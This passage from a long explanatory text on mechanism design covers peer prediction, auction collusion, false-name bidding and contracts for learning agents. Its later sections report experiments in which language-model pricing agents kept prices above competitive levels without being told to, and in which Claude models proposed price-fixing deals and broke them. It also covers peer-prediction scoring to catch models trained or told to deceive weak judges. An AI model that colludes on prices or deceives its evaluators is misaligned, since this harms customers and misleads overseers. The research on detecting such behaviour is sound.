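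The uninformative equilibria still exist, but they pay nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than full effort and honesty, provided that people can't tell the tasks apart before they start work. In one other equilibrium, everybody inspects carefully and then reports the opposite of what they saw. It pays the same because their reports match just as often. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this equilibrium unnatural, risky and unlikely in practice.

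The condition about telling tasks apart is more likely to fail. Suppose half of the stretches lie beside a mill. Both inspectors could call those dirty and the rest clean without looking at the water. They would agree about every shared stretch but only half of the unrelated ones, so each would earn 0.5 instead of 0.18. The regulator would learn nothing new, because it already knew where the mills are.

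To get rid of the equilibria in which nobody works, the regulator can add a few inspectors it trusts. As long as each inspector has some chance of being compared with a trusted one, guessing still earns 0 and careful work earns more than 0. The regulator doesn't have to pay more for matching a trusted inspector, or even know who the trusted ones are. But the payments may have to be very large. If that chance is one in fifty and everyone else is guessing, careful work earns 0.18/50 = 0.0036. To cover a cost of 0.9, the regulator would have to multiply every payment by 250, which would pay honest inspectors 45 per stretch once they were all working.

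### Scoring the forecast behind a report

The original peer-prediction method works with a single task. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) to get honest reviews of products and sellers. Each rater just reports what she observed. The system works out what somebody with that observation should expect another rater to report, then uses a proper scoring rule to score this forecast against the other rater's actual report, which takes the place of the truth.

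Take the river with 90% clean stretches again. If Carla reports "clean", the system forecasts that Dan will say "clean" with probability 0.78. If she reports "dirty", it forecasts 0.62. Under the quadratic rule, her payments are:

| | Dan says "clean" | Dan says "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| Carla says "clean" | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Carla says "dirty" | 0.85 | 0.62 |

If she saw dirt and Dan is honest, she expects 0.76 if she reports it and 0.73 if she lies. Simple matching penalized her for reporting an unpopular observation. Here she only has to choose the forecast that fits her beliefs, which an honest report always produces.

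The method makes strong assumptions. Carla, Dan and the regulator must agree on how common dirt is and how often inspectors make mistakes, and the system needs those numbers to calculate the forecasts. Carla's and Dan's observations must also be related. Koren (2026) points out in *Theorist Toolbox* that if the other person's report is unrelated to what you saw, always giving the same answer is at least as good as reporting honestly.

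Uninformative equilibria also remain. If both inspectors always say "clean", each gets 0.95, which is more than the 0.81 they would average by reporting honestly. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, say that the honest equilibrium typically doesn't pay the most. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), this problem and the need to know the prior probabilities are the main reasons such methods are rarely used.

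Budget balance, which was hard to achieve in shared projects, is easy here with a third inspector. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) propose charging each payment to someone other than the person whose report is being predicted. If Eve pays Carla for predicting Dan's report, Eve's own report can't change what she owes. The three can pay one another in a circle.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

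The regulator may want to ask about things it can't assign prior probabilities to, such as whether people like the look of the river or have ever tipped rubbish into it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids needing these probabilities by asking each person for their own answer and the share of people they expect to give each answer. His *Bayesian truth serum* gives a high score to answers that are more common than people predicted.

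It works because your own experience is evidence about other people's. Someone who saw dirt expects more people to report dirt than someone who didn't see it does. She therefore thinks the others underestimate how common her answer is, even if she expects to be in the minority.

Suppose hundreds of walkers pass one stretch, with the same probabilities as before. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the average predicted share (the geometric mean of the predictions):

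| | If the stretch is clean | If it is dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Share who saw dirt | 20% | 80% |
| Average prediction of that share | 24% | 34% |
| Score for saying "dirty" | −0.19 | 0.85 |
| Score for saying "clean" | 0.07 | −1.17 |

A walker who saw dirt thinks there is a 31% chance that the stretch is dirty. She expects a score of 0.13 if she says "dirty" and −0.31 if she says "clean". A walker who saw clean water expects 0.04 if she says so and −0.17 if she lies. A second part of the score uses the logarithmic rule to reward accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to take the prediction question seriously too.

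If everyone says "clean" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted, so it scores 0. Honest reporting is the equilibrium with the highest payoff, as it is under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

Prelec's method still assumes that people share the same prior beliefs, although the regulator doesn't need to know them. *Collective Revelation* gives the example of whether people prefer red or white wine. The theory assumes that each person's taste is an independent random draw and that everybody knows the odds. Real wine drinkers may disagree about those odds for reasons unrelated to their own taste.

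Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the guarantee holds only if a very large number of people answer each question. That is possible in an opinion poll but not when three students mark an essay. Witkowski and Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012, but it loses the protection against blanket answers, so if everyone gives the same answer, everyone gets the maximum payment.

### Honest reporting in experiments

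Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction mechanism, with almost 2,000 players. They told players a story about children collecting sweets on Halloween. A house is equally likely to be one of two types, where either 20% or 70% of the sweets are M&M's, with gummy bears making up the rest. Each child gets a sweet in secret and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays according to how the claims compare. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of one another's past claims. Each player earned $1 plus their average payment per round.

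The researchers tried four payment rules. The first two compared each player with one other, and the last two compared each player with all three others in the group:

| Payment rule | Honest play pays | Identical claims pay | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's more | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | About 46% on M&M's, a few on gummy bears | About 5% |
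| Matching pays, both equally | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| A three-to-one split pays best | 0.90 | 0.80 | Under 5% on such a split | None |
| Identical claims pay very little | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Players easily found the uninformative equilibria when these paid well. In the second game, several said afterwards that they had reported gummy bears because more players were likely to have received them. The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on identical claims but didn't make players honest. Many mixed their claims in ways that looked almost random.

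Another group received 0.90 per round whatever they reported, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategy, because the payments encourage people to look for a report that pays more than the truth.

That warning applies more to the Halloween game than to the river. The players already knew which sweet they had, so reporting it honestly took no extra effort, whereas an inspector on a flat wage could avoid a walk by staying at home. The players also faced the same small group for many rounds, which gave them time to find a shared answer. But the flat-pay group played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so isolation, as well as flat pay, may have contributed to its honesty.

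Surveys have given better results. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could catch false claims. The truth serum gave low scores to people who claimed to know the invented items, and people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims.

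Gao and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by John and others, who asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had used questionable research practices. More of them admitted it when the survey used the truth serum. Nobody could check those answers, but people rarely confess to bad research they haven't done, so the extra admissions were probably honest.

People who answer a survey once, on their own, have little chance to agree on a false answer and can't easily work out their own scores. They may simply believe the researchers who tell them that honest answers score best. If so, the results depend on trust as much as on the scoring formula.

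In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Peer prediction performed about as well as the markets in their online polls. It can also handle questions that never get a definite answer, which a prediction market can't settle.

### Scoring language models by peer prediction

Developers of language models have a problem similar to the regulator's. They often use one model to grade another's answers, but a weak judge can rate a stronger model's convincing falsehood as true. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead.

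Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, then estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give its answer, both with and without seeing the answer of another participant (the source). The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer misleads the expert, the score is negative. Each participant takes each role in turn.

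The expert is a language model, which assigns probabilities to text. The researchers can show it the question, along with a few earlier questions and answers, and read off the probability it gives to the target's exact words, so the expert doesn't have to know the right answer or judge anything.

They collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. To test the method in training, they first made a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and this second round of training didn't use the correct answers. Using a judge's grades to choose the preferred answers worked less well,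 even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from copies of the same model told to deceive. Peer prediction got better at this as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The pattern was similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A witness's honesty matters much more to a juror who has to rely on the witness than to one who can work out the case alone.

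The advantage disappears with larger experts. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the scores followed whether each answer was correct, using participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
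| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All of these correlations are low, partly because a continuous score can't closely track a yes-or-no result. But with the largest expert, correct answers tended to score slightly worse than incorrect ones. So a developer would need some questions with known answers to choose a suitable expert, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

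How well the method works also depends on the subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method does worst on questions where experts disagree or where nobody can reason their way to the answer, which are the questions where people might most want to use it.

### What the theorems guarantee

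Qiu and colleagues prove two results about participants and experts who try to maximise their scores. The first applies when everyone shares the same prior beliefs about how all the participants' answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

To prove this, suppose everyone else is honest. If a participant answers honestly, the expert can form the correct forecast of the target's answer. A false answer leads the expert to a different forecast, which can't score better on average under the logarithmic rule. So no participant gains by being the only one to lie.

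The other step compares equilibria. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, which measures how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. Rewriting an answer can remove information about the target's answer but can't add any, so no shared habit of lying can score higher than honesty. Lying can score equally well if everyone swaps the same two answers and the expert knows it. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) also interprets payments across several tasks as mutual information, using the example of hospitals that label medical images.

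Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since models learn from different data and people have different lives. Their other theorem instead assumes that each participant and expert draws its beliefs independently from the same population of possible beliefs. A lie that would fool one expert is less useful against a large and varied group, so with enough participants and experts, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody expects to gain more than a small amount ε by lying.

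The theorem asks for at least this many participants and this many experts:

(16K/ε) × log(K/ε + N/δ).

Here N is the number of possible answers, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and K measures how strongly answers can be related and how far beliefs can differ. With K = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives almost 1,500 of each for a question with four options, and about 1.6 million of each for free text of up to about 1,000 characters. The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, so the true requirement may be higher. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

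The formula gives a number that is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work with far fewer. In the experiments, larger groups of participants made honesty easier to detect, and combining experts usually beat the best single one, which fits the theorem's reasoning. But the theorem doesn't explain why one small expert was enough. It also applies to a variant that averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm, although Qiu and colleagues expect the simpler version to be good enough in practice.

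Both theorems address only whether one participant would gain by lying while the others are honest. They don't cover agreements among participants. In experiments with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

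## Guarding against collusion and false identities

The honesty proofs so far cover only one agent lying at a time. Some of the mechanisms that work best against a lone liar do badly when two agents lie together.

### Lying together about the dam

Under the pivot mechanism, farm 2 would have to pay 4 if it stopped the dam alone, and farm 3 would have to pay 7, which is more than either would save. But if both report a net value of −20, the reports add up to 8 − 20 − 20 = −32, and the regulator doesn't build. Farm 2 pays nothing because its report didn't change the decision. Without it, farm 3's false report would still have brought the total to −12. In the same way, farm 2's false report spares farm 3 from paying.

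The two farms get 0 instead of −1 and −4, and the group loses a project worth 3. The deal also needs no enforcement. If farm 2 reported honestly instead, the regulator still wouldn't build and farm 2 would still get 0, but farm 3 would become pivotal and owe 7.

Two farms can force through a bad project by both overstating its value. If a dam has a net value of 1 to each of them and −10 to a third farm, but both claim 20, the regulator builds it. No farm is pivotal, and the third farm bears the loss.

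### How a bidding ring works

In the second-price auction to clean a stretch of river, the farms had costs of 6, 8 and 11, and the town paid the cheapest farm 8. If the farm with a cost of 8 agrees to stay out, the next-lowest bid is 11, so the town pays 11. Bidders who make such an agreement form a *bidding ring*. This ring gains a total of 3. If the cheapest farm gives its partner half of that, it earns 3.5 instead of 2, and the partner earns 1.5 for staying out.

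The ring has to decide who will bid, and its members may lie to each other about their costs. They can hold their own auction to decide. If they know that the third farm will bid 11, the right to be the ring's bidder is worth 5 to the cheapest farm and 3 to its partner. In a second-price auction for that right, the cheapest farm wins at a price of 3, and the two split the money. But the partner gets half the price, so it has a reason to bid more than 3. So the ring, like the auction's designer, has to get honest reports while balancing the budget.

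A cartel also has to hold its members to their agreement without help from a court. In a second-price auction this is easy. The cheapest farm pays its partner 1.5 in advance and then bids 6. If the partner breaks the agreement, it can win only by bidding below 6, and it would then receive 6 for a job that costs it 8.

In a pay-as-bid auction, the cheapest farm gets a high price only if it makes a high bid, say 10.9. Its partner can take the 1.5, bid 10.8 and earn another 2.8. The ring can survive only if the partner has something to lose later. Suppose the town holds the same auction every year, and the ring breaks up after a betrayal. Betrayal then gains 2.8 once and costs 1.5 in every later year. If money next year is worth δ times as much as money now, the partner stays loyal when

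1.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.8,

which means that δ must be at least 0.65. If the ring had to split the same gain among four farms, each would get 0.75 and δ would have to be at least 0.79. Rings are therefore easier to sustain when they have few members and those members are patient.

### One bidder with two names

A single bidder can also enter an online auction under several names, which may take only an extra email address. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, treat this as a restricted form of collusion that is easier to carry out than the usual kind.

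Suppose a VCG auction sells two items. One bidder values the pair at 10 and has no use for a single item. A rival values the pair at 9. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 9. But the rival can enter under two names, each bidding 9 for a different item. These bids total 18, which beats 10, so each name wins its item. Each name pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value of the other bidders' winning bids. That value is 10 without the name and 9 with it, so each name pays 1. The rival gets both items for 2, although the other bidder values them more. If each name had bid 10, the rival would have paid nothing.

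No other auction can fully solve this problem. Yokoo and colleagues prove that if bidders can use false names, no auction of several different items can always be efficient and make honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy. With numbers, the proof goes as follows:

- One bidder values a pair of items at 12, and two others each want a different single item, which they value at 7. Efficiency gives the items to those two. Either of them would still win with a value just above 5, and the auction can't charge such a bidder more than that value. It can't charge the bidder with a value of 7 more either, or she would claim the lower value. Together the two pay at most about 10.
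- Now suppose one person values each item at 7. She could pose as those two bidders, so the auction can't charge her more than about 10 for both.
- Finally, suppose she values each item at only 5.5, or 11 in total. The items should go to the bidder who values them at 12. But if she claims to value each at 7, she wins both for about 10 and makes a profit.

VCG is safe from false names when the value a bidder adds to the total never grows as other bidders join. The rival's two names break this condition, because the second raises the total from 10 to 18 if the first is present and adds nothing if it isn't. Auctions of identical items meet the condition as long as each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. A factory buying pollution permits under Vickrey's pricing rule therefore can't cut its bill by bidding as two factories.

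### Messages in the American spectrum auctions

From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three for each of 493 local markets. Bidding ran in rounds and stayed open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise any bid. After each round, the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names. In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) describe how some bidders apparently used this system to send one another messages.

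USWest and McLeod kept outbidding each other for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. McLeod had held the highest bid in Waterloo, Iowa, since round 24, at $287,000. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo. The last three digits identified Rochester, and McLeod had to raise its offer to $345,000 to get Waterloo back. McLeod bid for Rochester once more. USWest then bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown, Iowa, and its next bid for Rochester won.

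Only six of the 153 bidders regularly sent such signals, but they won 476 licences, about 40% of the spectrum weighted by population. In two of the three groups of licences, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. In the third group, which the FCC reserved for small firms, signallers and other bidders paid about the same. After Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for differences between markets, however, they found that the signallers paid significantly less there too.

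Prices in the markets where bidders sent signals were hardly lower than elsewhere. Cramton and Schwartz argue that the signals may still have done harm. Bidders may have sent them mainly in the most contested markets, and the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down in markets where nobody retaliated. They also stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that the digits could be a coincidence. The lower prices paid by the six firms that signaled could also have other causes, since these firms may differ from the rest in ways the data don't show.

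Open bidding can help bidders divide the items even without coded messages. In another of Cramton and Schwartz's examples, two bidders compete for two identical items while the price rises from zero. Each bidder values the two items equally, at some amount between 0 and 100 per item. If both immediately settle for one item each, a bidder with a value of 60 gains 60. Holding out for both items gives her an expected gain of only 36, because the price keeps rising until her rival gives up. Under their assumptions, the immediate split is the only equilibrium when the price rises openly, whereas sealed bids also allow an equilibrium in which both bid honestly. So the clock format, which helps people avoid mistakes in a single-item auction, can also help them divide several items at low prices.

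### Language models that set prices

People in a ring usually have to communicate to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether pricing programs built on language models would keep prices high without communicating or being asked to. In each run, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They saw both prices and their own sales and profits, but they didn't know how demand worked. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating.

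Agents based on GPT-4 soon charged more than the competitive price, the price at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its own. When the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the wording that had led to higher prices. The agents charged an average of 1.79 for a product that cost 1 to make, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

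To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Both changes also erased other notes, but since they had opposite effects, the erasure alone can't explain the results. The agents apparently kept prices high partly because their notes linked price cuts to price wars.

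The same thing can happen in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents kept 11.5% of the value on average when their instructions mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often. The experiment had only 12 runs with each wording.

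Real competitors may differ more than these agents did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied how far ahead the agents' instructions told them to look:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
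| Two patient agents based on models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the calculation for the ring, in which impatience and extra members make betrayal more tempting. The exception is that three agents charged more than two did, although they took longer to settle on a price. A difference in model size didn't help customers either, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

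The effect of patience may depend on how the instructions describe it. Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, and prices barely changed. Those agents even wrote about price wars more often than agents who weren't told this. So a regulator can't assume that an instruction will have the effect theory predicts.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers based on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could message one another, but the more frequent colluders earned less. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines. According to that report, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

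Keeping a deal is harder. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a later Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and then broke 11 of them. A GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one. As with the ring in the pay-as-bid auction, a partner gains by undercutting the agreed price. That temptation may protect customers for a while, but agents that learn to punish betrayal could make their agreements hold.

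### Defences and their costs

A price ceiling limits what a ring can take. If the town refuses to pay more than 9 for a clean stretch, the ring of two gains 1 instead of 3. If all three farms join the ring, only the ceiling holds the price down. But in a year when the cheapest farm's cost is 9.5, the town gets no work done, even if a clean stretch is worth 15 to it.

Hiding the bids makes it harder to send signals and punish rivals. The FCC later replaced free bidding with a menu of fixed increments, so bidders had no spare digits for a code. It could also have withheld the bidders' names, so that USWest wouldn't have known whose licences to target. But hiding information means that bidders learn less from one another during the auction, and losers have to trust the auctioneer about who won. Sealed pay-as-bid auctions make it profitable to break a collusive agreement, but farms must then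 guess their rivals' bids, and the wrong farm may win.

The regulator can randomly pair inspectors who are paid for matching reports. Two friends among 50 inspectors would be paired only once in 49 times, so a private agreement would rarely raise their pay. Random pairing doesn't help with three farms on one river. It also doesn't remove the uninformative equilibria, since everyone can report "clean" without arranging it. If all the inspectors are copies of one language model, a random pair may make the same false report anyway.

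The town can also reward members who expose the ring. At δ = 0.9, a lasting ring is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15 to the farm that stays out, so a reward above 15 would tempt it to report the deal. Competition authorities do something similar when they spare the first cartel member to confess. A fine on the other member can pay for the reward, if that farm has the money. But if the reward is larger than the fine, two farms can set up a ring just to report it and share the difference. The town also has to require proof, or the reward will encourage false accusations.

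Some mechanisms depend on identity checks to stop participants from using false names. When the three farms used Cavallo's refunds to share out their pump, farm 3 got back 3. If it had registered an imaginary fourth farm with a value of 0, each refund would have been a quarter of the relevant amount instead of a third. Farm 3 would then have received 9/4 under each name, or 4.5 in total. Peer prediction is even more vulnerable to false names, because an inspector with two names could have her report scored against another report she wrote herself.

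Checks are expensive in an online market with thousands of small bidders, and a firm can still evade them by bidding through a relative or a shell company. In the auction of two items, the rival could gain as much as 9 by using two names, so a fee for each name would have to exceed 4.5 to be sure of deterring it. A fee that high would also drive away honest people who want one cheap item.

A designer can instead make extra names useless, for example by selling the two items as a single lot. But if two people each value a different item at 7, the lot goes to the bidder who values the pair at 10, which is 4 less than the total value of selling the items separately. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a less drastic auction in which honest bidding is still the best strategy even when bidders can use false names. In simulations,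 this auction produced more value than always selling everything as one lot, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient result.

### Contracts that leave nothing to collude about

In 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort asked what a designer can achieve when the agents can sign a secret side contract. Their method extends the revelation principle. If agents would respond to an official contract with a side deal, the designer can write the result of that deal into the official contract. The designer therefore needs to consider only *collusion-proof* contracts, which leave the agents no profitable side deal.

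Private information also limits the agents' side deals. Farms that don't know one another's costs have to persuade each other to join and be honest, just as the town has to persuade them. They can therefore miss deals that would have helped them all, as Myerson's buyer and seller can.

To keep collusion from raising the price, the town could offer a fixed 9 for the job and choose at random among the farms that accept. The farms with costs of 6 and 8 would both accept. The town would pay more than the 8 it pays in an honest second-price auction, but less than the 11 it pays a ring. Half the time, though, the farm with the higher cost would do the work. A side deal could avoid this. If the cheaper farm paid the other 1 to withdraw, it would get 2 for certain instead of an expected 1.5, and the other would get 1 instead of an expected 0.5. The town would still pay 9, and the work would cost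 6 instead of an average of 7. A designer therefore needs to prevent only the deals that raise the price or lead to a worse decision.

### How collusion shows in the data

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows how bidders can pass a collusion test that compares prices with a competitive benchmark and still cost the seller money. Suppose two bidders in a pay-as-bid sale each bid 4 half the time and 8 half the time. If they choose independently, the higher bid is 8 in three sales out of four, and the seller gets 7 on average. If they still bid 4 and 8 equally often but always match each other, the seller averages only 6. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so an investigator has to examine the bids jointly. The bidders don't need to communicate, because two agents built on the same model may react to public news in the same way.

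Joint patterns can also have innocent causes, because honest bidders respond to the same fuel prices and weather. An investigator can look for details that an honest explanation doesn't predict. A farm's honest bids should rise when the job is further away, but a token bid, which is meant to lose, need not. In the spectrum auction, the revealing details were bids that ended in market numbers and bids on licences that the bidder had otherwise shown no interest in.

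Investigators can sometimes also read AI agents' plans, but these can overstate or understate collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of language-model agents, found that some agents planned in writing to collude but often didn't do so. In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, the agents charged high prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war.

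## Testing mechanisms on learning agents and language models

A proof that a mechanism has a good equilibrium doesn't show that agents will find it. Suppose each farm gets the bonus of 3 only if all three clean, and every farm is still experimenting and cleans with probability x. A farm that cleans gets the bonus with probability x², so cleaning is better only when 3x² > 2, or x is above about 0.82. Farms that start by cleaning half the time will learn to stop, even though everybody cleaning is an equilibrium. Under the fine of 3, cleaning is better by 1 at every x, so the same farms will learn to clean.

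A line of algebra is enough to predict what agents will do in a case with three farms and one decision. When agents make hundreds of decisions in a changing environment, researchers have to run the agents and see what they do.

### Contracts for learning agents

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by letting it try actions and repeat the ones that bring more reward. When several programs learn in the same environment, each for its own reward, they can end up in social dilemmas just as people do. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Christoffersen and colleagues first presented a way for such programs to sign contracts.

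Their agents play a *Markov game*, which moves through a series of states. In each state the agents act, collect rewards and influence which state comes next. A contract specifies how much reward passes between the agents for each state and combination of actions, and its transfers always sum to zero. Before the game starts, the agents go through three steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract.
2. The others vote at the same time on whether to accept it.
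3. If they all accept, the transfers apply for the whole game. If anyone refuses, they play the original game.

The main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient if everyone can observe the state and the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), makes the same claim.

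The river example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose farm 1 proposes that any farm with a dirty stretch pays a fine of 3 to its neighbours, and that farms 2 and 3 also pay farm 1 a fee of 5.9 each. The fine leads all three farms to clean their stretches. Farms 2 and 3 each get 6 − 5.9 = 0.1, which is more than the 0 they would get without a contract, so they accept. Farm 1 gets 6 + 5.9 + 5.9 = 17.8.

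In general, let W\* be the highest attainable welfare and vⱼ what agent j gets if the contract fails. The proposer can keep up to

W\* − Σ vⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. A contract that led to lower welfare would leave less for the proposer to keep, so the proposer chooses an efficient one.

The proposer takes the whole surplus. If farm 1 raises its fee to exactly 6, the other two neither gain nor lose by accepting, but in equilibrium they must still accept. If they refused, farm 1 would want to offer them the smallest gain above zero, and no such amount exists.

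Software trained only on its own reward may accept very unequal offers, but people in bargaining experiments often refuse them even when refusing costs them money. If the farms drew lots each year to decide who proposes, each would get 6 on average, although one would still get everything in any given year.

### Can the contract still fail?

The theorem has a gap when more than one agent votes. Farms 2 and 3 can get stuck, as Ann and Bob could with their vetoes, because neither gains by being the only one to accept. Rejecting every contract and leaving the river dirty is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, with a welfare of 0. The proof in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* covers indifferent voters, but not voters who reject a good contract because they expect others to reject it.

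Voting in turn solves this problem. If farm 2 has accepted, farm 3's vote decides the outcome, and it accepts because 0.1 is better than 0. Farm 2 can foresee this, so it accepts too. Another solution is to assume, as Monderer and Tennenholtz did, that no player uses a strategy when another is never worse and sometimes better. This rules out voting against a contract that would leave you better off. Without some assumption of this kind, the claim about every equilibrium is true only if there is a single voter.

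Even with a single voter, the players can miss the highest total when the original game has several equilibria. In the earlier game of Chicken, Ann gets 1 and Bob 2 if she swerves and he goes straight, and Ann gets 2 and Bob nothing if they do the reverse. Suppose they expect to play Ann's favourite equilibrium if she proposes nothing, and Bob's favourite if he refuses a contract. Bob will then refuse any contract that gives him less than 2. The most they can get together is 3, so any contract he accepts leaves Ann with at most 1. She proposes nothing and gets 2, and their total is 2 instead of 3. To rule this out, the theorem also requires the players to expect the same equilibrium without a contract, whatever Ann proposes. The river example has only one such equilibrium, so it avoids this problem.

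### What the agents learned

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. In *Cleanup*, agents pick apples in an orchard that stops producing when waste builds up in a nearby river. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes time away from picking. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that strip a patch bare destroy it.

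The researchers compared contracts with three alternatives. In separate training, each agent learns from its own reward, without contracts. In joint training, the agents learn to maximise their total reward, which removes the conflict of interest. In *gifting*, which Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup proposed in 2020, an agent can give some of its reward to another agent as one of its actions.

Unlike a payment under a contract, a gift is voluntary. Suppose farm 1 plans to give farm 2 a gift of 3 for cleaning the water. Once farm 2 has cleaned it, farm 1 does better by keeping the 3. Farm 1 learns to stop giving, so farm 2 learns to stop cleaning.

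Contracts are harder to learn than the theorem suggests. Early in training, agents haven't learned to behave differently under a contract. If all three farms clean half the time with or without the fine, the transfers cancel out on average and signing looks no better than refusing. The agents may then stop signing before they discover how the contract can help them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore have the agents practise the game under many different contracts before they learn which ones to propose and accept.

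Agents trained this way reached high total rewards, and generally did better than agents trained separately or with gifting. But the researchers had already chosen the type of contract. In *Cleanup*, for example, the contract paid agents for removing waste, so the agents only had to settle how much to pay and didn't have to discover that they should pay for cleaning.

Haupt and colleagues show that giving agents more contracts to choose from raises the welfare they can reach in theory, even when they can't observe everything. It also gives them more to explore. A designer who believes that waste is the problem can shorten the search by offering only contracts about waste, but may leave out the contract the agents need if that belief is wrong.

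### Four dilemmas and six language models

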